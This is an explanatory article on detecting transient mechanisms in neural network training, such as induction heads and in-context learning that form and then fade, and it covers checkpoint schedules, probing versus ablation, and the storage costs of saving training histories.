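# How to detect mechanisms that formed during neural network training and are absent from the final model

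## What a vanished mechanism is and what must be observed to find one

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. At each step of training, the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this for thousands or millions of steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reconstruct the computations inside a network, usually study the network after the last step. But some computations form partway through training, affect the outputs for a while, and disappear before the end. Finding them requires records from the middle of the run. The basic record is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one step. A run's training history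 consists of its checkpoints, in order, and its logs.

### Basic concepts

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position, which successive layers update. These numbers are called activations and, unlike the weights, they differ from one input to the next. An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how strongly to "attend" to each earlier one, then copies in a mixture of what they hold, taking more from those it attends to strongly. After the last layer, the network gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

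A mechanism is a set of components that together compute something identifiable and affect the output. A mechanism's circuit is the subnetwork of attention heads and other components, including the connections between them, that implements a behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which consists of two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the next position. The second, the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this circuit in 34 transformers over the course of training. The paper defines an induction head by two properties, measured on repeated sequences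 of random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output raises that token's logit. Both measurements are numerical, so a researcher can compute them for every head at every checkpoint.

Induction heads matter partly because they support in-context learning (ICL), which means solving a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning means solving it from associations stored in the weights during training. Suppose a handwritten character always had the label 24 during training. If an input now pairs that character with the label 1 and then shows the character again, a network using ICL answers 1, and a network using in-weights learning answers 24.

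Grokking is a late change from memorising the training set to generalising beyond it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using only 30% of the possible pairs. Accuracy on those pairs quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the rest stayed low until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%.

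Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to measure how the behaviour changes. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. Activation patching copies activations from one run or checkpoint into another to test which ones restore or destroy a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A probe can predict a property accurately even when the network does not rely on that property. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons: the probe may be picking up a correlate such as word frequency, and later layers may never use what the probe reads.

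### A working definition

Let m(t) be some measure of a mechanism at training step t, for instance the loss of accuracy that follows when a researcher ablates a given head. Let m₀ be its null level, the value it takes when the mechanism is absent, and let ε be a margin for noise. The mechanism is transient if m(t) exceeds m₀ + ε at several successive checkpoints and is back within ε of m₀ at the last one. (Choosing m₀ and ε is a statistical problem in its own right.)

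Four checkpoints from two invented networks show what the definition demands of the data. Take m₀ = 0 and ε = 0.05.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Network B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The head produced most of the behaviour for half of the recorded history in network A, but never contributed in network B. The first and last checkpoints give 0.02 and 0.03 for both networks. Refining the measure would not distinguish them, because they differ only at the checkpoints in between. The definition requires several successive high values because a single one could be an accident of the test.

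What counts as "last" also depends on when the run stopped. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, with 12 layers by default, on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. A network could solve the task either by in-context learning (ICL) or by using information stored in its weights. To test for ICL, they randomly assigned the characters labels of 0 or 1, so that only the context could help and guessing would score 50%. ICL accuracy rose well above 50% and later disappeared, while in-weights learning slowly took over. Earlier work in the same setting had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and had seen no decline, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. A mechanism is therefore transient only with respect to a particular measure, run and stopping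 point.

The event is not visible in the ordinary training log either. In those experiments, the training loss kept falling while ICL disappeared. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a similar case in Pythia, a family of public language models with 154 released checkpoints each. The test prompts are sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is Mary. In the model with 160 million parameters, the share of prompts on which the correct name has a higher logit than the other name starts near one half, drops to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later rises to nearly 100%. From step 1,000 to step 10,000, loss on a fixed sample of text falls steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. Nine further runs with a different seed, data order or initialisation also fell below chance. The final model gets nearly all the prompts right,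 and nothing in its answers suggests that it once favoured the wrong name.

### Behaviour, causal role and decodable information

"The mechanism vanished" can refer to the loss of a behaviour, of a component's causal role, or of decodable information. A behaviour is a regularity in the outputs, which behavioural tests measure. A causal role is the difference a component makes to the outputs, which ablation and patching measure. Decodable information is whatever a probe can read from the activations. These three often do not rise and fall together.

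A behaviour can disappear while a component that helped produce it remains. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the loss of in-context learning (ICL) in a two-layer transformer that had only attention heads. In the hybrid strategy that replaced ICL, the network still copied a label from the context but chose which one using associations stored in its weights. To locate the change, they replaced the second-layer and output weights in every earlier checkpoint with those from the end of training. Apart from an initial plateau, each checkpoint behaved almost as before, so the induction heads in the second layer had hardly changed. The first-layer heads, however, had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Finding the second-layer heads in the final network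 would therefore be poor evidence that ICL was still present.

A mechanism can also vanish while the behaviour it produced remains. In the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, accuracy on the training pairs reaches 100% early, through memorisation, and stays there. A generalising algorithm forms alongside the memorised answers, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removes the memorising components. A behavioural test on the training pairs would not detect this change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports a milder case in language models, where the circuit for the Mary-and-John task keeps the same overall algorithm over training even when individual components change. One head can therefore lose its role without harming the behaviour.

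A causal effect can also change sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the activations at the second mention of the repeated name. This raised the average logit difference in favour of the correct name by 0.95 at step 2,000, but lowered it by 4.12 at the last checkpoint. They also identified 21 of the model's 144 heads that were pushing towards the wrong name at step 2,000, and replacing their outputs with averages raised the difference by 0.80. The head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished model was nearly inactive at step 2,000, with under 1% of its attention on the second mention. Tracing that head back from the final circuit through the checkpoints dates the recovery quite well, but it does not lead to the heads that caused the errors.

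Information that a probe can decode from a model can also form and then disappear during training. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) measures a signal in two Pythia configurations at ten checkpoints, from step 256 to step 143,000. The signal tracks the quality of the model's decisions beyond what can be read from its outputs. It forms early in both configurations. In the 24-layer configuration, it strengthens and later disappears, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text throughout. Probing only the final checkpoint would wrongly suggest that this architecture cannot represent the signal.

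Finding information in a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a tiny network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k and h₃ = k, and its output is h₂. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, but deleting either unit does not change the output.

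Trained networks show a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet ablating the directions the probe had found did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking attention to a randomly chosen position lowered it by 0.014. Further interventions indicated that the attention computation does use the depth information. The reverse also occurs in image models that count objects, where, according to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching some middle-layer activations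 changes the predicted count even though probes recover little count information from them.

Those comparisons are between parts of a trained network. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares checkpoints, using a task where Pythia models must recall which item the prompt paired with which name. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 70 of 400 trials correctly at step 1,000 and 128 of 400 at step 143,000. On the trials it got wrong, a probe found the right item in 75 of 330 cases at step 1,000 and 225 of 272 at step 143,000. Readable information grew much faster than correct output, but the probe used a separately selected layer at each checkpoint, so part of the growth may reflect a change of layer.

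A mechanism by definition affects the output, so if it disappears, its measured causal effect must disappear too. A lost behaviour or a failing probe is a reason to measure that effect, but doesn't prove that the mechanism has disappeared. Even if the effect is zero, the mechanism may be gone, dormant, moved to other components or reused for something else.

### Where the concern came from

Researchers were studying how networks change during training well before Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) first framed the neglect of training as a general fault. The title refers to the habit of explaining a trained model from its final state while ignoring how it developed. Saphra compared this habit to biology before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits by stories about their purpose. She argued that a feature of a trained network may be vestigial, like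 the human tailbone, with a function early in training and none now. It may also be a side effect that never had a function, or it may have been a precondition for something that developed later or competed with it. It is hard to tell which from the final weights alone.

In an example from her own work, she and her coauthors found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. They suspected that training runs were becoming trapped in separate regions, but the finished models also fitted another explanation, that one cluster might contain slower runs on their way to the other. Intermediate checkpoints helped to distinguish between the two. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over.

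Saphra worried mostly about misreading what remains in a network, but a vanished mechanism may leave nothing to misread. Her advice, "Don't just look at the final checkpoint in training," applies to both problems. She qualified it by saying that causal claims need interventions as well as observation, and that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. She also said the extra checks add very little overhead, which is most true when someone has already saved and released the checkpoints.

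Later measurements suggest that many features vanish during training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) fitted feature dictionaries (learned sets of directions that describe activations, only a few of them active at a time) to Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters at seven checkpoints. Features appeared, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. They counted deaths using thresholds for how often a feature fires and how well it matches one at the next checkpoint, so some deaths may be failures of matching. The count could also be too low, because the first 1% of training lies between two checkpoints, steps 0 and 1,000, and a feature that formed and vanished between them would appear in neither.

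Investigators first save checkpoints densely, because a stage that was not saved can be recovered only by rerunning the training. They then use measures that need little compute to screen the whole history for stretches where something seems to rise and fall. Within those stretches, they track the candidate mechanism across checkpoints with behavioural tests, probes and feature dictionaries. They ablate or patch it at the checkpoints where it seems active to establish that it affected the output. They repeat these interventions on the last checkpoint to confirm that the effect is absent there, and search for the function in other components. Finally, they rule out artefacts, such as a probe that no longer fits the activations or a threshold that a noisy measure crossed by chance.

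## When the final weights are enough and when they are not

If two training runs took different routes but ended with exactly the same weights, the finished networks would give the same output on every input and respond identically to every ablation. Final-only analysis, which means interpreting the last checkpoint without any earlier one, can in principle answer any question that must have the same answer for both runs, such as what the model computes now. Questions whose answers could differ between the runs need a training history. These include whether the model once had a mechanism that it later lost, in what order its abilities formed, when it lost an ability, and what caused a surviving component to take its current form.

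*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) addresses both types of question in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Ablating function-vector heads sharply lowered accuracy on prompts with ten worked examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. These ablations require only the final weights.

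The finished models also suggest that induction heads and function-vector heads are separate groups. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both functions. Earlier checkpoints, however, showed that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost their induction behaviour as the new function grew. No head changed in the opposite direction. In the final weights, function-vector heads still tend to score higher on induction than most other heads, but that correlation has many possible explanations and is hard to interpret without the training history. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

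### In-context learning that rose and faded

Those heads survived in a new role, but the small transformers that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023 lost a whole capability, in-context learning (ICL). The models learned to label images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The default setup used 1,600 characters with 20 images of each. Every training input contained eight image-label pairs followed by a query image. Three of the pairs showed the query's character, three showed a single distractor character, and two showed other characters. The distractor appeared as often as the right character, so a model could not solve the task by repeating the most common label.

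Each character kept the same label throughout training, so in-context learning and in-weights learning both gave the right answer on every training input. Training accuracy could not show which one the network was using.

The ICL test used random labels, so labels memorized during training didn't help. Singh and colleagues paired it with an in-weights test, which kept the usual labels but left the query's character out of the context, so only memorized labels could help. Chance accuracy on this test was 1 in 1,600. With both random seeds, in-weights accuracy rose slowly as ICL faded.

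Stephanie Chan and colleagues ran the earlier study in 2022 and stopped training too soon to see this decline. They had seen ICL fade under other conditions, for example when some training inputs contained no match for the query, but here it looked persistent. They were right about the network they had, but it would be a mistake to assume from its last checkpoint that ICL would persist with further training.

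Whether a decline in ICL is detected depends on the test as well as the length of the run. In some shorter runs with 12,800 characters, the standard ICL test showed no decline, but a stricter test already showed a clear one. The stricter test swapped the familiar labels of two characters, so that context and memory pointed to opposite answers. A researcher using only the standard test would have missed the decline even with every checkpoint.

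The fading occurred in several configurations. Adding layers had no consistent effect on it, while wider networks and more characters slowed it. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with word-fragment representations from LLaMA, a family of language models, which they used to build eight datasets. ICL did not form under every random initialisation, but it later faded wherever it formed. These were small networks trained on a labelling task, and the paper lists the absence of large language models as its main limitation.

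Singh and colleagues found that strengthening L2 regularisation flattened and then stopped the decline in ICL, at least for as long as they trained. L2 regularisation adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it favours solutions with small weights. In some of these runs, in-weights learning was transient instead. When the penalty strength exceeded 0.0001, the decline in ICL returned and in-weights accuracy never rose. They inferred that ICL needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Penalising only the image encoder or only the multilayer perceptrons (the layers that process each position separately) helped preserve ICL, but penalising only the attention layers did not. This agrees with earlier evidence that multilayer perceptrons store much of what a network memorises.

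Without the penalty, these networks replaced a general strategy with memorised associations, the reverse of grokking. The mechanism that training discards is therefore not always cruder than the one it keeps. The change was also gradual. In their 2025 follow-up, Singh and colleagues found that ICL and the hybrid strategy that replaced it coexisted from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences. So there may be no exact point at which a capability is lost, even when the complete training history is available.

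### When to expect fading, and what happens in language models

A theory of when ICL should fade comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*. They model a network as a mixture of two predictors:

f(x) = α(x)·g(x) + (1 − α(x))·h(x)

Here x is an input with its context, g predicts from memory using the query alone, h predicts by averaging the labels in the context, and α(x), between 0 and 1, is the weight on memory. If there are C possible labels and the network has seen a query N times, the best memory predictor's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by about ((C − 1)/2)·(ln N)/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The context predictor's loss has a floor, because h always gives some weight to irrelevant labels in the context. If the memory predictor's loss can fall below that floor, then after enough repetitions α(x) should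 move towards 1 and ICL should fade. If the labels are too noisy to memorise well, ICL should last.

Two-layer transformers trained on artificial data behaved much as predicted. With little noise in the inputs, ICL faded as the dataset grew, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With twice the noise, it did not fade. The theory is less helpful for explaining the 2023 result, where both strategies could in principle solve the task equally well, and Chan and colleagues do not resolve that case.

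They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight facts about where people live. They began each test prompt by stating that the person lived in a different, invented city. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised one. Memorisation can therefore override context in a real language model, although deliberately training a model on eight facts is very different from ordinary pretraining.

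Capabilities can disappear and return during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families with public training histories. One test presents sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar swings occurred when the examples in a prompt reversed the usual labels for positive and negative reviews, contradicting what the model had learned in training. Pretraining loss and standard benchmark scores looked stable throughout.

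Wen and colleagues checked whether a single noisy update could explain the swings, and found that one more training step barely changed the answer probabilities. Their evidence is behavioural, so it does not identify the components responsible, and the capability was not permanently lost, since it returned 20 billion tokens later. Still, the swings make the last checkpoint a less reliable basis for conclusions. If the run had ended at 2.19 trillion tokens, an analysis of only the final model would have correctly found that it failed the test, but would have missed that the model passed at the previous checkpoint and would have passed again at the next.

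The difference can carry over into later training. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo3 checkpoints the same mathematical fine-tuning and then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens, which had done well on their tests, scored 36.3%, and the one from 4.9 trillion, which had done badly, scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also outperformed the final pretraining checkpoint.

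*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) describes a more lasting decline. During pretraining, language models get better at predicting how people read until a tipping point, after which this ability levels off or gets worse. Aoyama and Wilcox trace the tipping point to the rapid emergence of specialised attention heads. According to their experiments, the emergence of these heads changes how the model learns afterwards, so that further training keeps lowering the fit to human reading. The heads' attention patterns do not cause the decline directly. Ablating the heads in the finished model would probably be a poor way to find the cause, because the harm came through the training that followed.

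The order in which abilities formed can be just as hard to recover. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models start to prioritize task-relevant words in a prompt over conflicting examples long before their accuracy rises above chance. A finished model has both abilities, so examining it alone may not reveal which came first.

None of these studies shows a language model permanently losing ICL during pretraining. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that ICL may persist because natural language has a very large number of distinct items, most of them rare. Both properties delayed the fading of ICL in their experiments, but they warned that much longer training might still cause the loss.

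### The case for the final weights

A deployed model acts only through its current weights, so a mechanism that has completely disappeared cannot produce an output. Anyone concerned with what the model will do therefore has reason to focus on the last checkpoint. The effects of further training also depend on the current weights, the optimiser state and the new data, regardless of how the model reached that point. The training history may suggest where to look in the final network, but claims about that network have to be tested on the network itself.

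Earlier checkpoints can also mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) compares models trained from scratch on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints understated what a model could do after completing a training schedule of that length. A low score partway through a run is therefore weak evidence about a model whose training is scheduled to end at that point.

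Some circuits are also stable enough that one checkpoint can represent many. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked how Pythia models performed four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads changed roles, but performance on the tasks held up. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head began copying the correct name in the Mary-and-John task after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, a head that continued sequences such as numbers or weekdays stopped doing so just as another took over the function.

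To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues reconstructed it from the last checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model. One group of heads detects the repeated name, and a second group uses this to direct the copying heads to the other name, which they copy to the output. Another group lowers the repeated name's logit. For each step, they ablated the expected heads and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed steady after the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. An explanation of this circuit based on the last checkpoint therefore also holds for much of the run.

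Some circuits in the final weights appear early in training, which is another point in favour of using those weights. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) studied three models with about 1 billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network to process each token. The paper screens for induction heads by running the models on sequences of random tokens and comparing each head's attention to the token an induction head would pick out with its attention to other positions. A head passes if the ratio is at least 50.

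Three heads passed this screen in the final OLMo 1B, after 3,048 billion tokens. Two of them already passed at 10 billion, about 0.3% of the way through training, but the third did not pass until the last checkpoint. Pythia 1B also had most of its final circuit in place early, with two of its final three heads passing by 6 billion tokens, or 2% of its run.

### Why surviving circuits say little about the rest

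The early-arrival figures describe only heads that are in the final circuit. Suppose that circuit consists of heads A, B and C. If an early checkpoint has A and B, two-thirds of the final circuit is already there. The figure is still two-thirds if the checkpoint also has 18 other heads that later disappear. A study that starts from the final circuit estimates how likely a mechanism that exists now is to have existed earlier. Estimating how likely an early mechanism is to have disappeared by the end requires starting from the early checkpoints.

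Xu did this too, by screening every head again at each checkpoint. Of the heads that passed either when the circuit first formed or at the end, only 29% to 33% passed at both points, depending on the model. In OLMo 1B, the difference came entirely from heads that joined later. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest induction heads at formation fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, so a graph of only the final heads would have left them out.

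Ablation showed that some of this turnover was causal. Three heads in Pythia 1B lost their induction pattern and came to attend mostly to the first token of the input. When the circuit formed, removing them lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing them changed it by +0.3 points, no more than removing random heads from the same layers. The model could still do induction, so a behavioural test would not have revealed that these heads had stopped contributing. This is close to a natural-language example of a transient mechanism, but the definition requires several successive values, and the heads were ablated at only two checkpoints.

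The ratio for one of the OLMoE heads fell from 156 to 1, yet removing the head at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points. The head had switched to finding the earlier occurrence of the current token, a step that induction depends on. Someone looking only at its attention score would have counted it as vanished. Xu studied a single training run of each model, and final accuracy on the artificial test was only about 4% to 5%, so the evidence for the turnover is stronger than the evidence for the particular heads and the exact effect sizes.

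The stability that Tigges and colleagues found comes from a similar selection. They chose tasks that small finished models can perform, took the algorithm from the last checkpoint, and tested for it only at checkpoints where every type of component was present. That design can show whether the final algorithm persists once formed, but it is badly suited to finding a different mechanism that came before. Dahiya and Blondin used the same kind of prompt and the same size of Pythia model, and found such a mechanism in heads that favoured the wrong name at step 2,000. That step corresponds to about 4 billion tokens, around the time when the name-copying heads were forming, so both results can be correct.

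A set of checkpoints that misses the start of training has the same bias in a milder form. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits one feature dictionary jointly to many checkpoints of Pythia 1B. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the share of features that peak early and then decay falls from 24.1% to 0.02%.

### Choosing by type of question

If a question must have the same answer for any two training runs that end in identical weights, the last checkpoint is the first place to look. If the answer could differ, researchers need to save or obtain a training history before making the claim.

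| Question | Is the last checkpoint enough? | What else to examine |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model compute on these inputs, and which components does it use? | Yes | Nothing earlier |
| Does the model still have a given capability? | Yes, if the test separates the possible strategies | Nothing earlier |
| Did another mechanism exist before? | No | Early checkpoints, searched without reference to the final circuit |
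| Which of two abilities formed first? | No | Checkpoints on both sides of each change |
| Why does a surviving component have its present form? | Rarely | The same component at earlier checkpoints |
| When did the model lose a capability? | No | The same behavioural test at every checkpoint |
| Is the last checkpoint typical of the end of the run? | No | Its nearest neighbours |
| Would a capability survive longer training? | No | A longer run |

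## Choosing which checkpoints to keep and paying for them

Each training step overwrites the previous weights, so whoever runs the training has to decide in advance which steps to save. They usually don't know which mechanisms will form or how long they will last. The save schedule puts an easily calculated limit on what anyone can find later.

### How far apart checkpoints can be

Suppose a mechanism is present from step a to step b, and the run saves a checkpoint every s steps. In the worst case, one checkpoint falls just before a and the next comes almost s steps after a. A checkpoint is therefore certain to fall inside the interval only if s is at most b − a. The working definition of a transient mechanism requires several successive high values, so one checkpoint isn't enough. Guaranteeing k checkpoints requires s to be at most (b − a)/k.

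Many schedules multiply the step number by a constant ratio r from one checkpoint to the next. With r = 2, the run saves steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On a logarithmic scale, these steps are log(r) apart, and a mechanism that lasts from step a to step b spans log(b/a). About log(b/a)/log(r) checkpoints fall within that span, and at least one is guaranteed to only if r is smaller than b/a. So the number of checkpoints that capture a mechanism depends on how long it lasts relative to when it began, whereas with even spacing it depends on how many steps the mechanism lasts.

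The table shows how many checkpoints each of four schedules saves during the lifetime of three example mechanisms in a 143,000-step run. One mechanism is present from step 1,500 to step 8,500, one is brief and early, and one is late.

| Schedule | Checkpoints in the run | Steps 100–200 | Steps 1,500–8,500 | Steps 110,000–120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
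| 0 and powers of two | 19 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 144 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 | 154 | 1 | 7 | 11 |

For checkpoints at powers of two, the formula gives log(8,500/1,500)/log(2), or about 2.5. The actual count is two or three, depending on where the interval falls. Here it is three (steps 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192), but it would have been two if the mechanism had ended at step 8,000.

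The last row shows why schedules often combine logarithmic and even spacing. The gaps between powers of two are shorter than 1,000 steps before step 1,000 and longer after it. Combining the schedules gives roughly the shorter gap everywhere, and the early part adds only about ten checkpoints. Pythia's developers used this schedule. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) calculate in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* that 1,000 Pythia steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. A mechanism late in the run therefore has to last at least that long for a checkpoint to be certain to contain it. The early part also has gaps, such as the one between steps 256 and 512.

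The spacing can also change smoothly. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) lets the gap between checkpoints grow in a straight line, from s₀ = 100 steps at the start to s₁ = 25,000 steps at the end of a run of t₁ = 1,000,000 steps. The number of checkpoints after step 0 and up to step t is then

n(t) = t₁/(s₁ − s₀) · ln(1 + (s₁ − s₀)·t/(s₀·t₁))

which comes to 221 over the whole run, or 222 with step 0. About 33 of them would fall between steps 1,500 and 8,500. But the first checkpoint after step 0 comes at step 101, so this schedule would be a poor choice for someone interested in the first hundred steps.

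Researchers rarely analyse every checkpoint they have, and the subset they choose further limits which mechanisms they can detect. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Five of them (steps 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000) fall within the example mechanism's lifetime. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints, but only one falls within that lifetime because the set goes from step 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 13,000. It also omits step 2,000, where Dahiya and Blondin found the heads that favoured the wrong name. The set was presumably adequate for its own purpose, but a subset chosen to describe slow trends can reveal almost nothing about a mechanism that lasts a few thousand steps, even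 if it has more checkpoints than a subset that would find the mechanism.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

The storage needed is the number of checkpoints times the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint takes 14 GB and 154 checkpoints take about 2.2 TB.

Those files contain only weights, which are not enough to resume training. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. In a common setup, each average takes 4 bytes, and the optimiser also keeps a 4-byte copy of the weight, because 2 bytes are too coarse for very small updates. With the 2-byte weight, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 GB per checkpoint and about 15 TB for the history.

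Weights are enough for any analysis that runs the saved network on chosen inputs. These analyses include behavioural tests, probes, feature dictionaries, ablation, activation patching and weight transplants, which replace part of one checkpoint's weights with the same part from another.

Resuming training from a checkpoint requires the full state. Researchers may resume training to replay a run, which means rerunning it deterministically to recover weights that nobody saved. They may also fork a run by continuing from a saved point under changed conditions, for instance to find out whether a mechanism would have survived with less weight decay. Both also require the order of the training data, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators. Otherwise, a difference between two forks might come from different batches.

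Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, ran such forks with a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 97. From each selected checkpoint, Truong continued training three times with a temporary tripling of weight decay and three times without it. The two runs in each pair started from the same optimiser state and processed the same batches in the same order, so they differed only in weight decay. After 500 steps, the effect on test loss was highly repeatable, with checkpoints accounting for 93% of the combined variance from checkpoints and chance differences between continuations. By 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had dropped to 53%. Even in a tiny network with careful controls, one pair of forks is fairly weak evidence about what happens thousands of steps later, so a researcher should budget for several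 pairs.

A compromise is to save the weights often and the full state rarely. In the 7-billion-parameter example, saving the other 12 bytes per parameter at every 10,000th step, from 0 to 140,000, adds about 1.3 TB to the 2.2 TB for the weights. Retraining from the nearest earlier full save can then reach any other step in fewer than 10,000 steps, which is at most 7% of the run.

### Checkpoints saved in case of a crash

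Large training runs already save their full state regularly so that they can resume after hardware failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 523 checkpoints in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs used to train a language model with 102 billion parameters. Each checkpoint took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds to save, but these times are rough because the monitoring system sampled only every 30 seconds. Saving took 0.2% to 0.6% of training time, depending on the phase of training.

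That overhead is low, but it may not be typical. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which saving took up to 12% of training time, and 43% in extreme cases. On a cluster like Lablup's, saving 154 extra checkpoints for research at 30 seconds each would add about 77 minutes, even if training stopped completely during each save.

Crash-recovery checkpoints are timed differently from research checkpoints. If a save takes δ and failures come on average every M, a standard estimate of the best interval between saves is √(2δM). For the main phase, Lablup reported 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, which give an interval of about 45 minutes, though the actual interval was 133.5 minutes. The formula doesn't account for what the network is learning, so it produces evenly spaced checkpoints, with no extra ones in the first few hundred steps, where a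 researcher would most want them.

The two kinds of checkpoint also differ in how long anyone needs them. Operators need only the latest working checkpoint to recover from a crash, so they can delete the older ones, but they don't always do so. Storage use on Lablup's cluster rose from 450 to 963 TB during the 55 days, mostly because checkpoint files accumulated. At the reported 1,295 GB each, 523 checkpoints would have needed about 677 TB. That is more than the 513 TB increase, so operators probably deleted some or wrote smaller ones.

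Saving a research copy of only the weights before each checkpoint is deleted would take fairly little storage. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of this model take about 204 GB, less than a sixth of the full checkpoint, and 154 copies would take about 31 TB, under 2% of the cluster's storage. Someone has to arrange this before the run starts, because a deletion policy that nobody thought about can easily destroy most of a training history.

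### The cost of analysing a training history

Storing checkpoints often costs less than analyzing them. Fitting a separate feature dictionary to every layer at every checkpoint requires 28 dictionaries for 7 checkpoints and 4 layers, and 3,696 for all 154 checkpoints of a 24-layer Pythia model. If each dictionary took one hour on one GPU, the small study would take 28 hours and the full one 154 days.

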